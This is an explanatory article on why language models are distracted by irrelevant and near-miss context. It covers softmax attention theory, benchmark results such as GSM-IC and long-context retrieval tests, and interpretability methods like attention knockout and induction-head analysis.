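# Attention and internal mechanisms behind distraction by irrelevant context in language models

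## How a transformer reads its context, and what counts as distraction

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, called the prompt, and predicts how it continues. Besides a question, a prompt usually contains search results, output from other software or earlier conversation, which researchers call the context. Some of the context is usually irrelevant to the question. Models tend to answer worse when this irrelevant material is present, sometimes giving a name or figure from the wrong passage. This failure is called distraction.

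Most large language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. In a transformer, only one mechanism, called attention, carries information from one part of the text to another. An irrelevant passage can therefore affect the answer only through attention, so most attempts to explain distraction start there.

### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table learned during training. Each vector is a list of numbers, with hundreds in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The model sends these vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at each token position the residual stream. An early layer's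 output stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, and the feed-forward block (called the "MLP" in many papers) processes information within one position (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). In models that generate text, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions.

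After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another learned table, the unembedding matrix. The result is one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Given "The capital of Germany is", a competent model gives "Berlin" the highest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 2 to every logit would change nothing.

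### What a head reads and what it writes

An attention block consists of many heads, small units that work in parallel. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic, which in simplified notation runs as follows. To update position i, a head computes a query vector qᵢ from the residual stream at that position. For every position j that it can read, it computes a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The attention score compares the query with the key:

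sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the number of dimensions the head works in, often 64 or 128. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The weights are shares of the head's reading and sum to 1, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. Finally the head adds up the values in proportion to their weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix O, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i:

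oᵢ = (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ) O

Elhage and colleagues observed that this computation has two separable parts. The queries and keys determine where the head reads, and the values and output matrix determine what it writes. Suppose a head at the end of the Germany prompt puts 60% of its attention weight on the word "Paris" in an earlier sentence. We can't tell from that weight alone whether the head raises the logit of "Paris", raises the logits of capital cities in general, or adds something with no visible effect on the prediction, because that depends on the values and output matrix.

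A passage in front of the question can therefore affect the answer in several ways. Heads at the final position may read the passage and write some of its content there. They may also read less from the question, since some of their attention weight goes to the passage. Heads at the question's tokens may also have read the passage in earlier layers, so that what later heads read from "Germany" is slightly different from what it would be without the passage.

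### Five kinds of context

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use a classification developed in earlier work, which distinguishes five ways that accompanying text can relate to a question, and illustrate it with the Germany query. They place a sentence before the query and measure how much the logit of the correct token, "Berlin", changes from its value for the query alone. They call this change the gold-logit shift.

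| Kind of context | Relation to the question | Example | Gold-logit shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | Contains the answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual | Asserts a competing answer | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |
| Related | Same relation, different entity | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant | Coherent statement from an unrelated domain | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
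| Random | Arbitrary word or string | "Calculator." | −0.2 |

If all other logits stayed the same, a shift of −1.1 would cut the odds of "Berlin" to a third, and a shift of +4.8 would multiply them by about 120. A longer irrelevant sentence, about computers performing mathematical simulations, lowered the logit by 2.3, nearly as much as the false claim about Munich did.

These figures are for one query, and Kukreja and colleagues don't say which model produced them. Their averages over many questions, for five open-weight models, are smaller and less uniform. Golden context raised the correct logit by between 0.5 and 1.0. Paragraphs of about 100 tokens on unrelated subjects lowered it in all five models, by 0.5 to 1.9. Short unrelated prefixes lowered it in four models but raised it by 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. By default, the researchers picked the short irrelevant sentence that did the most damage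 for each question. Random picks gave the same qualitative pattern, but the size of the drop depended on how strongly the selection favored damaging sentences.

There is a second reason to read the table with care. Logits have no absolute scale, so a fall in the correct token's logit hurts the answer only if its competitors fall less. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, short unrelated prefixes lowered the correct logit by 1.45 on average, yet its lead over the strongest competitor shrank by only 0.28. Most of the loss was common to both. The reverse can happen too, when the correct logit holds still and a rival's rises. (Which heads lie behind the shifts is a question for intervention experiments.)

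Surprisingly, the sentence about France in the table helps even though it contains nothing about Germany, apparently because it demonstrates the task of giving a country and then its capital. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports a similar case. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured continuations such as "love" and "football". When the prompt began with a sentence saying that Russia's primary language is Russian, the top candidates became "Spanish", "Spain" and the first fragment of "Castilian".

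A distractor is any text in the prompt that supplies no evidence about the answer to the question. This definition depends only on the text's content, so whether a distractor harms the model's output has to be measured. Counterfactual context does not fit the definition well, because it does offer an answer, though a false one. Researchers usually study it separately, as a conflict between claims in the prompt and what the model learned in training.

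### Near-miss passages

Distractors do the most harm when they resemble the question. A near-miss passage is a distractor that is close to the question in topic, wording or format but lacks the answer. Many papers call it a "hard distractor" or "hard negative".

Such passages are a by-product of retrieval-augmented generation, a common set-up in which a search component, the retriever, finds passages that seem to match the question and pastes them into the prompt. An invented example:

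> Passage 1: Road vehicles first crossed the Harwick Bridge in 1931.
>
> Passage 2: The Harwick Tunnel opened to traffic in 1958.
>
> Passage 3: Barley tolerates poorer soils than wheat does.
>
> Question: In what year did the Harwick Bridge open to traffic?

Passage 1 is the gold passage, which contains the answer. Passage 2 is a near miss. It has the same place name and a year where the answer would appear, and its wording ("opened to traffic") matches the question more closely than the gold passage does. Passage 3 is plainly irrelevant, and a retriever would rarely return it.

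A retriever selects passages that resemble the question, so even the irrelevant ones it returns resemble it. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which distracting passages lowered answer quality but random ones did not. It also confirms, with its own measures, that the irrelevant passages strong retrievers return are more distracting than those from weak retrievers.

By this definition, "The capital of France is Paris" is also a near miss, yet it made the right answer more likely. This is probably because models learn the capital of Germany in training, so a parallel sentence only has to show what sort of word should follow. The opening year of the Harwick Bridge appears only in the prompt, so the model has to pick between two years there, and a passage with the right form but the wrong year competes with the correct one.

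### Distraction in older and newer models

Earlier work had shown that added sentences could mislead question-answering systems. For large language models, the standard reference is *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It introduced GSM-IC, a test made by adding one irrelevant sentence, in many variants, to each of 100 school arithmetic problems. One problem asks for Jessica's age, given that she is six years older than Claire and that Claire will be 20 in two years. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father 20 years ago and doesn't change the answer, which is 24.

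The researchers tested two OpenAI models from 2022. When prompted to reason step by step, code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved every variant they tried for only 6 of the 100 base problems. In some errors, the model used the wrong figure directly in its calculation. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, while her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. The model wrote that Maria buys soap every ten months and calculated that she spends $960 a year instead of $48.

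Irrelevant sentences again did more harm when they resembled the problem. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence stayed on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was off-topic. Sentences that reused a name from the problem also did more harm than sentences with new names. The model could still solve nearly all the problems given enough attempts, however. When Shi and colleagues drew 20 answers per problem, at least one was correct 99.7% of the time. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information also raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%.

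Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones show the same effect. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated arithmetic problems from graphs of reasoning steps, which let them control exactly how many irrelevant steps each problem contained. These irrelevant steps led models to choose wrong reasoning paths and to make more arithmetic errors.

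Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, might seem well placed to discard what they do not need. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven of them on eleven datasets, first clean and then with a random document, a random chat history or a machine-written near miss in the prompt. Near misses did the most damage to the average score of all seven. For Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro the average fell from 77.8 to 48.0, a relative drop of 38%; for the much smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B the drop was 81%. Longer reasoning did not help, and accuracy declined as the chains grew. (Their study also examines attention on the distractor tokens, as later measurements do in more detail.)

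The damage was less even than the averages suggest. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which a single very low score drags down, and the 81% figure is due in large part to one tool-use test on which the small model fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With near misses in the prompt, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, a test of questions that draw on several retrieved documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Random documents lowered its MultihopRAG score by three points, which roughly fits the older finding that random passages are harmless, but they lowered DeepSeek-R1-0528's score on the same test from 70 to 41.

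### Tools for looking inside

Scores like these show that distraction happens. Researchers use a handful of methods to find out how it happens, and much of the disagreement in this field is about which conclusions each method can support.

Reading attention weights is the most direct method. The researcher records the weights of one or more heads and adds up the share that falls on each passage. This sum ignores the value-output half of the head, so a passage may receive a large share of the attention even though the head writes almost nothing from it. Ferrando and colleagues note that the field generally regards raw weights as unfaithful explanations of behaviour, and they describe corrected measures that account for the size of the written vector.

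Direct logit attribution examines what a head writes. The final logits are a sum of contributions from all heads and feed-forward blocks, so multiplying a single head's output by the unembedding vector for "Berlin" shows how much that head directly adds to the token's logit. Comparing two tokens, such as "Berlin" and "Computers", avoids the problem that logits have no absolute scale. The method misses a head's indirect effects, which come from changing the input to later layers.

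A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states to predict some property, such as whether a passage is relevant to the question. High accuracy on examples the probe has not seen shows that the states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A powerful enough probe may also partly learn the task by itself, so careful researchers compare it with a probe trained on random labels.

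The remaining methods interfere with the computation. Ablation switches a component off by setting its output to zero or replacing it with an average from other prompts. Setting the output to zero can push the model into states that never occur in normal use. Later components also sometimes compensate for the missing one, which hides its role. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess-playing models, warns that a single type of intervention gives weak evidence, because the effect may be an artifact of that intervention.

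Activation patching swaps an internal state between two runs. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), which applies the method to models that handle images and text, sets out the usual steps. For distraction they would go like this:

1. Run the model on the bare Germany query and store the output of one head.
2. Run it on the same query with "Computers are useful." in front, and note how far the logit of "Berlin" falls.
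3. Repeat the second run with the stored output in place of the head's own.
4. Compute the recovery: the part of the fall that the swap undoes, divided by the whole fall. If the logit fell by 2 and the swap restores 1, recovery is 50%.

A successful patch shows that the swapped state can change the answer, but not necessarily how the model usually produces an answer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites a demonstration in which a patch reproduced the expected output through components that are normally dormant.

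Attention masking, or attention knockout, blocks chosen positions from reading other chosen positions. For example, a researcher can stop the final position from reading a distractor, in all heads or in a few, by removing the corresponding attention scores before softmax. Kukreja and colleagues explain that this removes the distractor's contribution and also increases the head's remaining weights so that they sum to 1 again. If the distractor held 20% of a head's weight, each remaining weight grows by 25%. An improvement after masking may come from either change.

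Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort evidence by the question it can answer, using Judea Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactual. Attention weights can show whether models read more from the wrong passage when they err. Direct logit attribution can show which token a head's output favours, and a probe can show whether relevance is recoverable from the model's states. All of these are associations. Ablation, patching and masking are interventions, which test whether altering a component changes the output on the prompts tested. If it does, the component still may not be the only mechanism, or even the usual one. Counterfactual claims concern a single failure, such as whether a particular wrong answer would have been right had one head read something else. Joshi and colleagues regard most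 claims of this sort as unverifiable without specially controlled data.

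## Theory: how softmax attention divides weight among competing passages

Part of the explanation for distraction follows from the softmax formula. Softmax weights grow exponentially with score, so a few passages that score almost as high as the evidence can take more weight from it than thousands that score far below it.

### The weight on the evidence

Take one head at the final position and suppose, for simplicity, that it gives each passage a single score. Write s* for the score of the gold passage and sⱼ for the score of distractor j. The weight on the gold passage is

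a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(s*) gives

a* = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ)), where mⱼ = s* − sⱼ

Here mⱼ is the margin by which the gold passage outscores distractor j. A distractor that ties with the gold passage adds 1 to the denominator. One that trails by one point adds 0.37, and one that trails by eight points adds 0.0003.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *THE FIRST DROP OF INK*, illustrate the formula with a gold passage that scores 9, near misses that score 8 and filler that scores 1:

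| Distractors in the context | Weight on the gold passage |
|---|---|
| 100 filler | 0.97 |
| 99 filler, 1 near miss | 0.71 |
| 90 filler, 10 near misses | 0.21 |
| 100 near misses | 0.03 |

A near miss scores seven points higher than filler, so it receives as much weight as e⁷, or about 1,100, filler passages. Reducing the gold passage's weight to 0.21 with filler alone would require about 11,000 filler passages.

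Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state in *Let's (not) just put things in Context* that if at least m distractors score within Δ of the evidence, the evidence's attention weight can't exceed 1 / (1 + m·exp(−Δ)). Ten distractors within one point therefore cap it at 0.21, whatever else the prompt contains. They also calculate the margin needed in the worst case, where every other token is an equally strong distractor. To keep half the weight, the evidence must outscore the distractors by the natural logarithm of their number, which is 6.9 points for a thousand tokens and 11.8 for 128,000.

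### Why the first near misses cost the most

In the table, the first ten near misses lower the gold passage's weight by 0.76 and the next ninety lower it by only 0.19. Gao and colleagues prove that the decline always has this shape:

1. Let the context hold T distractor tokens, of which a share p belongs to near misses and the rest to weaker distractors. Near misses trail the gold passage by a margin Δₕ, and the weaker distractors trail it by a larger margin Δₑ.
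2. If all the distractors were weak, they would add A = T·exp(−Δₑ) to the denominator. If all were near misses, they would add B = T·exp(−Δₕ), which is larger. The question and instructions add a constant C.
3. For a mixture, a*(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)A + pB + C).
4. The denominator, D(p) = 1 + A + C + p(B − A), is a straight line that rises with p.
5. The slope of a* is −(B − A)/D², which is negative, so every added near miss lowers the weight. The second derivative is 2(B − A)²/D³, which is positive, so each one lowers it by less than the one before.

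When A and B are both much larger than 1, the shape of the curve depends only on their ratio, exp(Δₑ − Δₕ). The published formula omits the number of tokens in the gold passage. Including it would divide both A and B by that number, which would raise the curve but not change the ratio or the proof.

### Accuracy in 128,000-token contexts

Gao and colleagues then checked whether accuracy follows the same pattern. They took questions from four public datasets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They shuffled the gold passage among distractors of 100 to 150 tokens each, in contexts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. For near misses, they used Wikipedia passages that BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, ranked as relevant to the question, and used GPT-4o-mini to remove any that contained the answer. The other distractors were repeated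 filler text about green grass and blue sky or random Wikipedia passages. Each setting had 200 questions, and GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers.

To measure how early the damage comes, they divided the accuracy lost by the time near misses make up 10% of the distractors by the accuracy lost at 100%. A straight-line decline would give a drop ratio of 0.1. These are the results for Natural Questions with filler at 128,000 tokens:

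| Model | Accuracy with no near misses | With 10% | With 100% | Drop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 45.5 | 32.5 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 0.50 |

(Gao and colleagues quote 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B, but their own accuracies work out at 0.63. The 0.58 fits Llama-3.1-8B.)

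The effect is weaker in some other settings. On PopQA, the first 10% accounted for only 4 of the 18 points that Qwen3-Next-80B eventually lost. In 4,000-token contexts, where 10% is about three passages, Llama-3.1-8B's score on Natural Questions did not fall until the share was much higher. Random passages also did harm in the longest contexts. With no near misses, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.5 among random Wikipedia passages and 68.0 among filler, though Qwen3-Next-80B scored 91.5 with either.

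The explanation holds only if near misses score much closer to the gold passage than filler does. Gao and colleagues measured this on retrieval heads, the small fraction of heads that find the needed passage in the context and carry its content to the output. They used 50 questions to select the heads with the highest scores on the gold passage and the other 150 to measure margins. In Llama-3.1-8B, filler trailed the gold passage by 7 to 10 points, while near misses trailed it by only 2 to 3. Near misses outscored filler by 5.83 points on average, so one near-miss token gets about as much attention weight as 340 filler tokens. If near misses make up 10% of the distractors, they get 97% of the weight that goes to distractors. The gap was wider in Llama-3.2-1B, at 6.52 points.

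The figure of 340 is rough because it comes from average scores per passage, while softmax adds up exponentials, so one token with a very high score (the wrong year, say) can outweigh the rest of its passage. The researchers also chose heads by raw score, and adding the same amount to all of a head's scores would change its rank without changing any of its weights. The gap also shrank from 8.0 points when near misses were 1% of the distractors to 4.1 when they were 90%, which lowers the exchange rate from about 3,000 filler tokens to 60. Gao and colleagues point out that this makes the first drop even steeper than the fixed-margin formula predicts.

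### What filtering recovers

If most of the damage comes from the first few near misses, removing some near misses from a context that contains many should help little. Gao and colleagues tested this by shrinking contexts from 131,000 tokens to 27,000. In one series, they started with 80% near misses and 20% random passages and removed near misses at each step. In the other, they started with 20% near misses and 80% random passages and removed random passages.

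As the context shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series. Removing near misses gave clearly higher accuracy only at the last step, when their share was 3% in the first series and 97% in the second. In a further test, the share of near misses stayed at 20%, 50% or 80% while the context shrank, and the three accuracy curves largely overlapped. The paper concludes that most of the benefit of filtering comes from shortening the context, and that it is better to keep near misses out in the first place.

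The formula for a* doesn't predict these results. In the second series, the number of near-miss tokens stayed at about 26,000. If random passages weigh as little as filler, removing them should barely have changed the weight on the gold passage. In the first series, near-miss tokens fell from about 105,000 to 21,000 by the 47,000-token step, which should have raised that weight about fivefold. Yet accuracy improved about equally in both series. Either random passages compete for attention much more strongly than filler, or long contexts hurt accuracy in some way that the weight on the gold passage doesn't capture.

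### A bound from the highest-scoring distractor

The convexity proof uses average margins. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, instead consider how high the highest-scoring distractor is likely to be. Adding distractors gives more chances for one of them to score unusually well, even if the average stays the same. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

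- One item in the context decides the answer, and its attention score is at most γ.
- The scores of N distractors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
- When the weight on the decisive item is below a threshold ρ, accuracy is at most a₀, a base rate such as that of guessing.

The proof is short. Let b = γ + log((1 − ρ)/ρ). If any distractor scores above b, that distractor alone pushes the decisive item's weight below ρ. The chance that a single distractor stays below b is Φ(b/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the chance that all N do is Φ(b/σ)ᴺ. Accuracy therefore satisfies

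Accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) · Φ(b/σ)ᴺ

Suppose the base accuracy is 0, the threshold is one half, σ is 1 and γ is 3. Then b is also 3, and Φ(3) is 0.99865. The bound is 0.87 for 100 distractors, 0.26 for 1,000 and practically zero for 10,000. To keep the bound from falling, γ must grow roughly as σ√(2 log N). This growth is slow enough that a margin of about 4.2 restores the bound to 0.87 at 10,000 distractors.

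But the bound is very generous, because it considers only the top distractor and ignores the combined weight of the others. In the same example, 100 distractors add about 165 to the denominator, while the decisive item adds e³, or about 20. The item's weight is therefore only about 0.11, far below the threshold. Under the theorem's own assumptions, accuracy would be near zero, yet the bound permits 0.87. To hold half the weight, the item would need a score of about 5.1 with 100 distractors and 9.7 with 10,000. The required score grows in proportion to log N, as in the worst case of Bansal and colleagues. The top distractor outweighs the others combined only when scores are much more spread out than in this example. Ghaffari and colleagues mention that the distractors' combined weight can cause failure, but they leave it out of the bound.

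Ghaffari and colleagues also tested their assumptions on the logarithm of the attention that each distractor sentence received in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. The values were not normally distributed in Gemma, and with 100 distractors they were not independent in either model. The highest values in Llama were still 93% to 97% of the predicted √(2 log N), where N is the number of distractors. In Gemma they were close to the prediction with 20 and 100 distractors, but with 50 the average maximum was 4.18 against a predicted 2.80. The researchers offer the theorem as a diagnostic and warn against using it to predict a particular model's accuracy.

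N in the theorem means effective distractors, those with a real chance of scoring near the evidence, so it can be much smaller than the number of passages. When Gemma-3-4B had to find a secret code among generic filler sentences, accuracy stayed at 100% with as many as 400 of them. With 50 distractors in total, replacing one filler sentence with a decoy lowered accuracy to 67%, two decoys lowered it to 33% and five to 7%, with 15 trials each. This looks like strong support, but the decoys differed from the true sentence only in the number they gave, so the model apparently had no basis for choosing between them. Guessing would give 50%, 33% and 17%, which is within chance of the results. By the definition used so far, such decoys are conflicting claims and not distractors. (A separate record-lookup experiment, in which the right record was identifiable, is better evidence on what makes a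 distractor compete.)

Under the theorem, a filter that keeps K of N distractors lowers the exponent in the bound from N to K, but the answer is probably lost whenever the filter discards the evidence. Ghaffari and colleagues tested filtering with GPT-4.1 on HotpotQA questions in contexts of up to 512,000 tokens, using BM25 to keep 16 passages. At 512,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 70.9% on questions whose evidence survived the filter. But the filter lost some of the evidence for 21% of the questions, and overall accuracy rose only from 57% to 59%. Keeping 192 passages raised overall accuracy to 64%, though with 100 questions that gain may still be due to chance. The filter also made the prompt much shorter, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer distractors from that of a shorter prompt, as Gao and colleagues tried to do.

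### Why softmax attention spreads out as inputs grow

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that enough tokens of any kind will eventually dilute attention, even if few of them score close to the evidence. Suppose all of a head's scores lie between a minimum and a maximum that differ by δ, the spread. With n tokens, the numerator in the softmax formula is at most the exponential of the maximum, and the denominator is at least n times the exponential of the minimum. No token's weight can therefore exceed exp(δ)/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows if δ stays fixed.

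They then show that such limits exist in every layer of a standard transformer, provided its heads can read the whole context. The vocabulary is finite, so the input vectors lie in a bounded region. Feed-forward blocks are continuous functions, which map a closed bounded region to another one, and attention only averages vectors within such a region. The scores therefore stay within fixed limits however long the input is, so a trained model's margins can't keep growing with the context in the way the bounds above would require.

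The context length at which this matters depends on the spread δ. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average spread of 5.69 in the heads of Google's Gemma 2B, ranging from 2.28 to 14.78. With the average spread, no token could receive more than 7% of a head's weight in a file of that length, or 0.2% in a context of 128,000 tokens. With the largest spread, the limit would have no effect until the context exceeded 2.6 million tokens. The theorem constrains typical heads at ordinary lengths, but it allows much more concentrated attention in the sharpest heads, which are the most likely to do retrieval.

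A small experiment shows that dispersion can cause errors. Veličković and colleagues trained a one-head network to report the class of the highest-valued item in sets of at most 16 items. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Random guessing among the ten classes would be right 10% of the time.

Large models also put less attention on the evidence as contexts grow. Bansal and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to find one faulty entry in a bank's transaction log and averaged the attention on the relevant tokens over all heads and layers. As the log grew from 512 tokens to 9,560, that attention fell from 0.46 to 0.04 and accuracy fell from 36% to 1%. On a similar task, finding a bug in a code repository, attention fell from 0.64 to 0.12 and accuracy from 50% to 10%.

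A longer context does not necessarily reduce attention to the evidence, because the proof limits only the weight of each token, not the total share of a passage that grows with the context. *LongGuard* (2026) examined six guardrails, models that screen text for harmful content. Attention shifted from the unsafe passage to the surrounding text as that text grew. When the researchers lengthened the context by repeating the unsafe passage instead, attention to it was higher at 32,000 tokens than at about 250.

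### From attention weight to the answer

These arguments are about weights, but the weight on the gold passage doesn't determine the answer by itself. In the worked example with ten near misses, the gold passage gets 0.21 of the weight and each near miss gets about 0.08. The gold passage gets e, or about 2.7, times as much weight as any one near miss, however many there are. If the near misses all suggest the same wrong year, their combined weight can give that year the highest logit, but if each suggests a different one, the right year may still come out highest. This may be why Llama-3.1-8B still answered 62% of questions correctly when all its distractors were near misses. It is also a reason to doubt the threshold in the extreme-value theorem, below which accuracy can be no better than the base rate.

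Attempts to raise the weight on the evidence have had mixed results. One method is to lower the temperature, which means dividing all scores by a number below 1 to widen the gaps between them. When Gao and colleagues lowered Llama-3.1-8B's temperature to 0.9, accuracy fell at every share of near misses, probably because the model had learned to work at a temperature of 1. Bansal and colleagues had more success by briefly retraining only the query matrices on the prompt at hand. On the longest bank logs, this raised attention on the relevant tokens from 0.04 to 0.25 and accuracy from 1% to 8.4%. But when the log grew from 512 tokens to 2,536, the retrained model's accuracy fell from 28% to 14.4% while its attention hardly changed (0.42 and 0.41), so something besides dilution must have caused that loss. Comparing attention on questions that a model gets right and wrong is a more direct test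 of how much the weight matters.

The formulas also describe one head at a time. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, and if some give the gold passage too little weight, others may still carry its content to the final position. Later layers can also partly compensate. Veličković and colleagues note that the residual stream preserves information that a head with dispersed attention failed to pass on, and that later layers can widen the spread of scores again. Their theorem implies that such repairs must fail at some context length, but it doesn't give that length for any real model.

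Writing out intermediate steps gives a model more chances to attend to the evidence, but each new token uses the same attention mechanism. Bansal and colleagues prove that the evidence's value vector contributes to a head's output at a generated token only in proportion to the attention weight on the evidence. Extra reasoning therefore helps only if some step attends to the evidence. In their experiments, extra reasoning raised accuracy in short contexts, but the benefit almost disappeared in long ones.

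## Measuring why near-miss passages match the question

The theory starts from attention scores and does not explain where they come from. The query and key vectors that produce each score encode the current token, the tokens before it, the topic of the sentence and the position in the text. A key in the wrong passage can score highly by matching the query on any of these.

The near miss in the Harwick example shares the question's wording, has the format of an answer, is on the right topic (the opening of a local transport link), and appears closer to the question in the prompt than the gold passage does. Retrieved passages tend to vary in all four respects together, so we can't tell from the harm they cause which one matters.

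### Induction and the length of a match

The best-understood kind of match is induction, in which a head looks for an earlier copy of the current token and reads whatever followed it. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, write the pattern as A B … A → B. If a prompt contains "Harwick Tunnel" and later "Harwick" again, induction raises the logit of "Tunnel". Elhage and colleagues traced this to two heads working in sequence:

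1. In an early layer, a head at each position reads the token just before it and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. The position of "Tunnel" now also holds the information that "Harwick" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Harwick" produces a query that matches keys with "Harwick" as the preceding token. The key at "Tunnel" gets a high score.
3. The head copies the token it reads there, which raises the logit of "Tunnel".

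A year in the wrong passage can therefore score highly because of the words in front of it. Suppose the model begins its answer with "The Harwick Bridge opened to traffic in". The last four words also come right before 1958 in the near-miss passage, while only "in" matches the words right before 1931 in the gold passage.

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured how attention varies with match length in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, on 100 extracts of 2,048 tokens from four novels. For each key, Oskin counted how many of the preceding tokens matched the most recent tokens at the query. The table gives the lift, which is the attention on keys with a given match length divided by the head's average attention at the same distance, so a lift of 1 means no preference.

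| Heads | One matching token | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,024, weighted by attention | 1.71 | 3.80 | 4.6 |
| Layer 18, head 0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 |
| Layer 20, head 6 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 66.7 |
| Layer 20, head 20 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The single heads come from a group of 13 in layers 15 to 22 that copy from earlier occurrences of the current token. In all 13, the second matching token at least doubled the lift, while longer matches added less than 30% more.

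Attention weights are exponentials of scores, so a ratio of lifts gives a rough estimate of the difference in score. Going from one matching token to three or more corresponds to an increase of about 1 point in the pooled heads and 2.3 points in layer 20, head 6. Gao and colleagues found that near misses score only 2 to 3 points below the gold passage in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B. If the two models are similar, a few repeated words could close much of that gap.

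But induction accounts for little of the attention weight in novels. After excluding attention sinks, which are tokens that absorb weight while contributing little content, Oskin found that 3.4% of the remaining weight went to induction and 18.4% went to content words at least 65 tokens back. Induction may matter more in a prompt full of retrieved passages, because such a prompt often repeats the question's words, while novels rarely repeat whole phrases.

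The 13 heads respond to more than repeated phrases. Oskin compared a slightly larger set of 16 such heads with a simple rule that picks the earlier occurrence with the longest matching run of tokens. The heads and the rule chose the same occurrence about half the time. In about a tenth of cases, only the heads led to the right next token, and the occurrence they chose usually shared no preceding token with the query. In one example, the heads completed "said the" from "said my convict to the sergeant", which appeared hundreds of tokens earlier in the same novel. This suggests that the heads also match on scene or referent. Oskin did not measure how common such low-overlap occurrences are among all the candidates, so it is unknown how strongly the heads prefer them.

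### Three hundred records in one format

Ghaffari and colleagues varied the text of the distractors while keeping their number and length fixed. Each prompt held 300 short records, about 20,000 tokens in all, and one of them answered a question such as "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?" (Dragonstone). The other 299 were of one of four kinds:

- *Unrelated filler* consisted of catalogue notes on unrelated objects.
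- *Same-domain* records gave facts from the same fictional world about other things, such as battles or lineages.
- *Same-format* records used the gold record's exact template, "Authoritative record: X's castle is Y", for characters with different names.
- *Near-alias* records used that template for characters with the same surname, such as Renly Baratheon.

The table gives accuracy, with the number of valid responses in brackets.

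| Distractors | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated filler | 100% (51) | 100% (60) | 100% (about 22) |
| Same domain | 100% (36) | 100% (60) | 100% (about 20) |
| Same format | 88.9% (36) | 96.7% (60) | about 85% (about 16) |
| Near alias | 100% (32) | 98.3% (60) | about 89% (about 14) |

Same-format records hurt performance most in all three models, although their names had almost nothing in common with the name in the question. Their overlap, measured by shared three-letter sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.01, compared with 0.32 for near aliases. Similar names therefore can't explain the errors. If the harm depended on the number of shared words, near-alias records would cause more of it, because they have the same template and also a matching surname.

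This does not rule out word matching in general, because the overlap measure covers only names. Every same-format record also repeats "castle", a word from the question, right before a wrong answer, and induction heads respond to that kind of repetition. Separating format from wording would require records that mention castles in varied sentences, and records that use the template for some other attribute.

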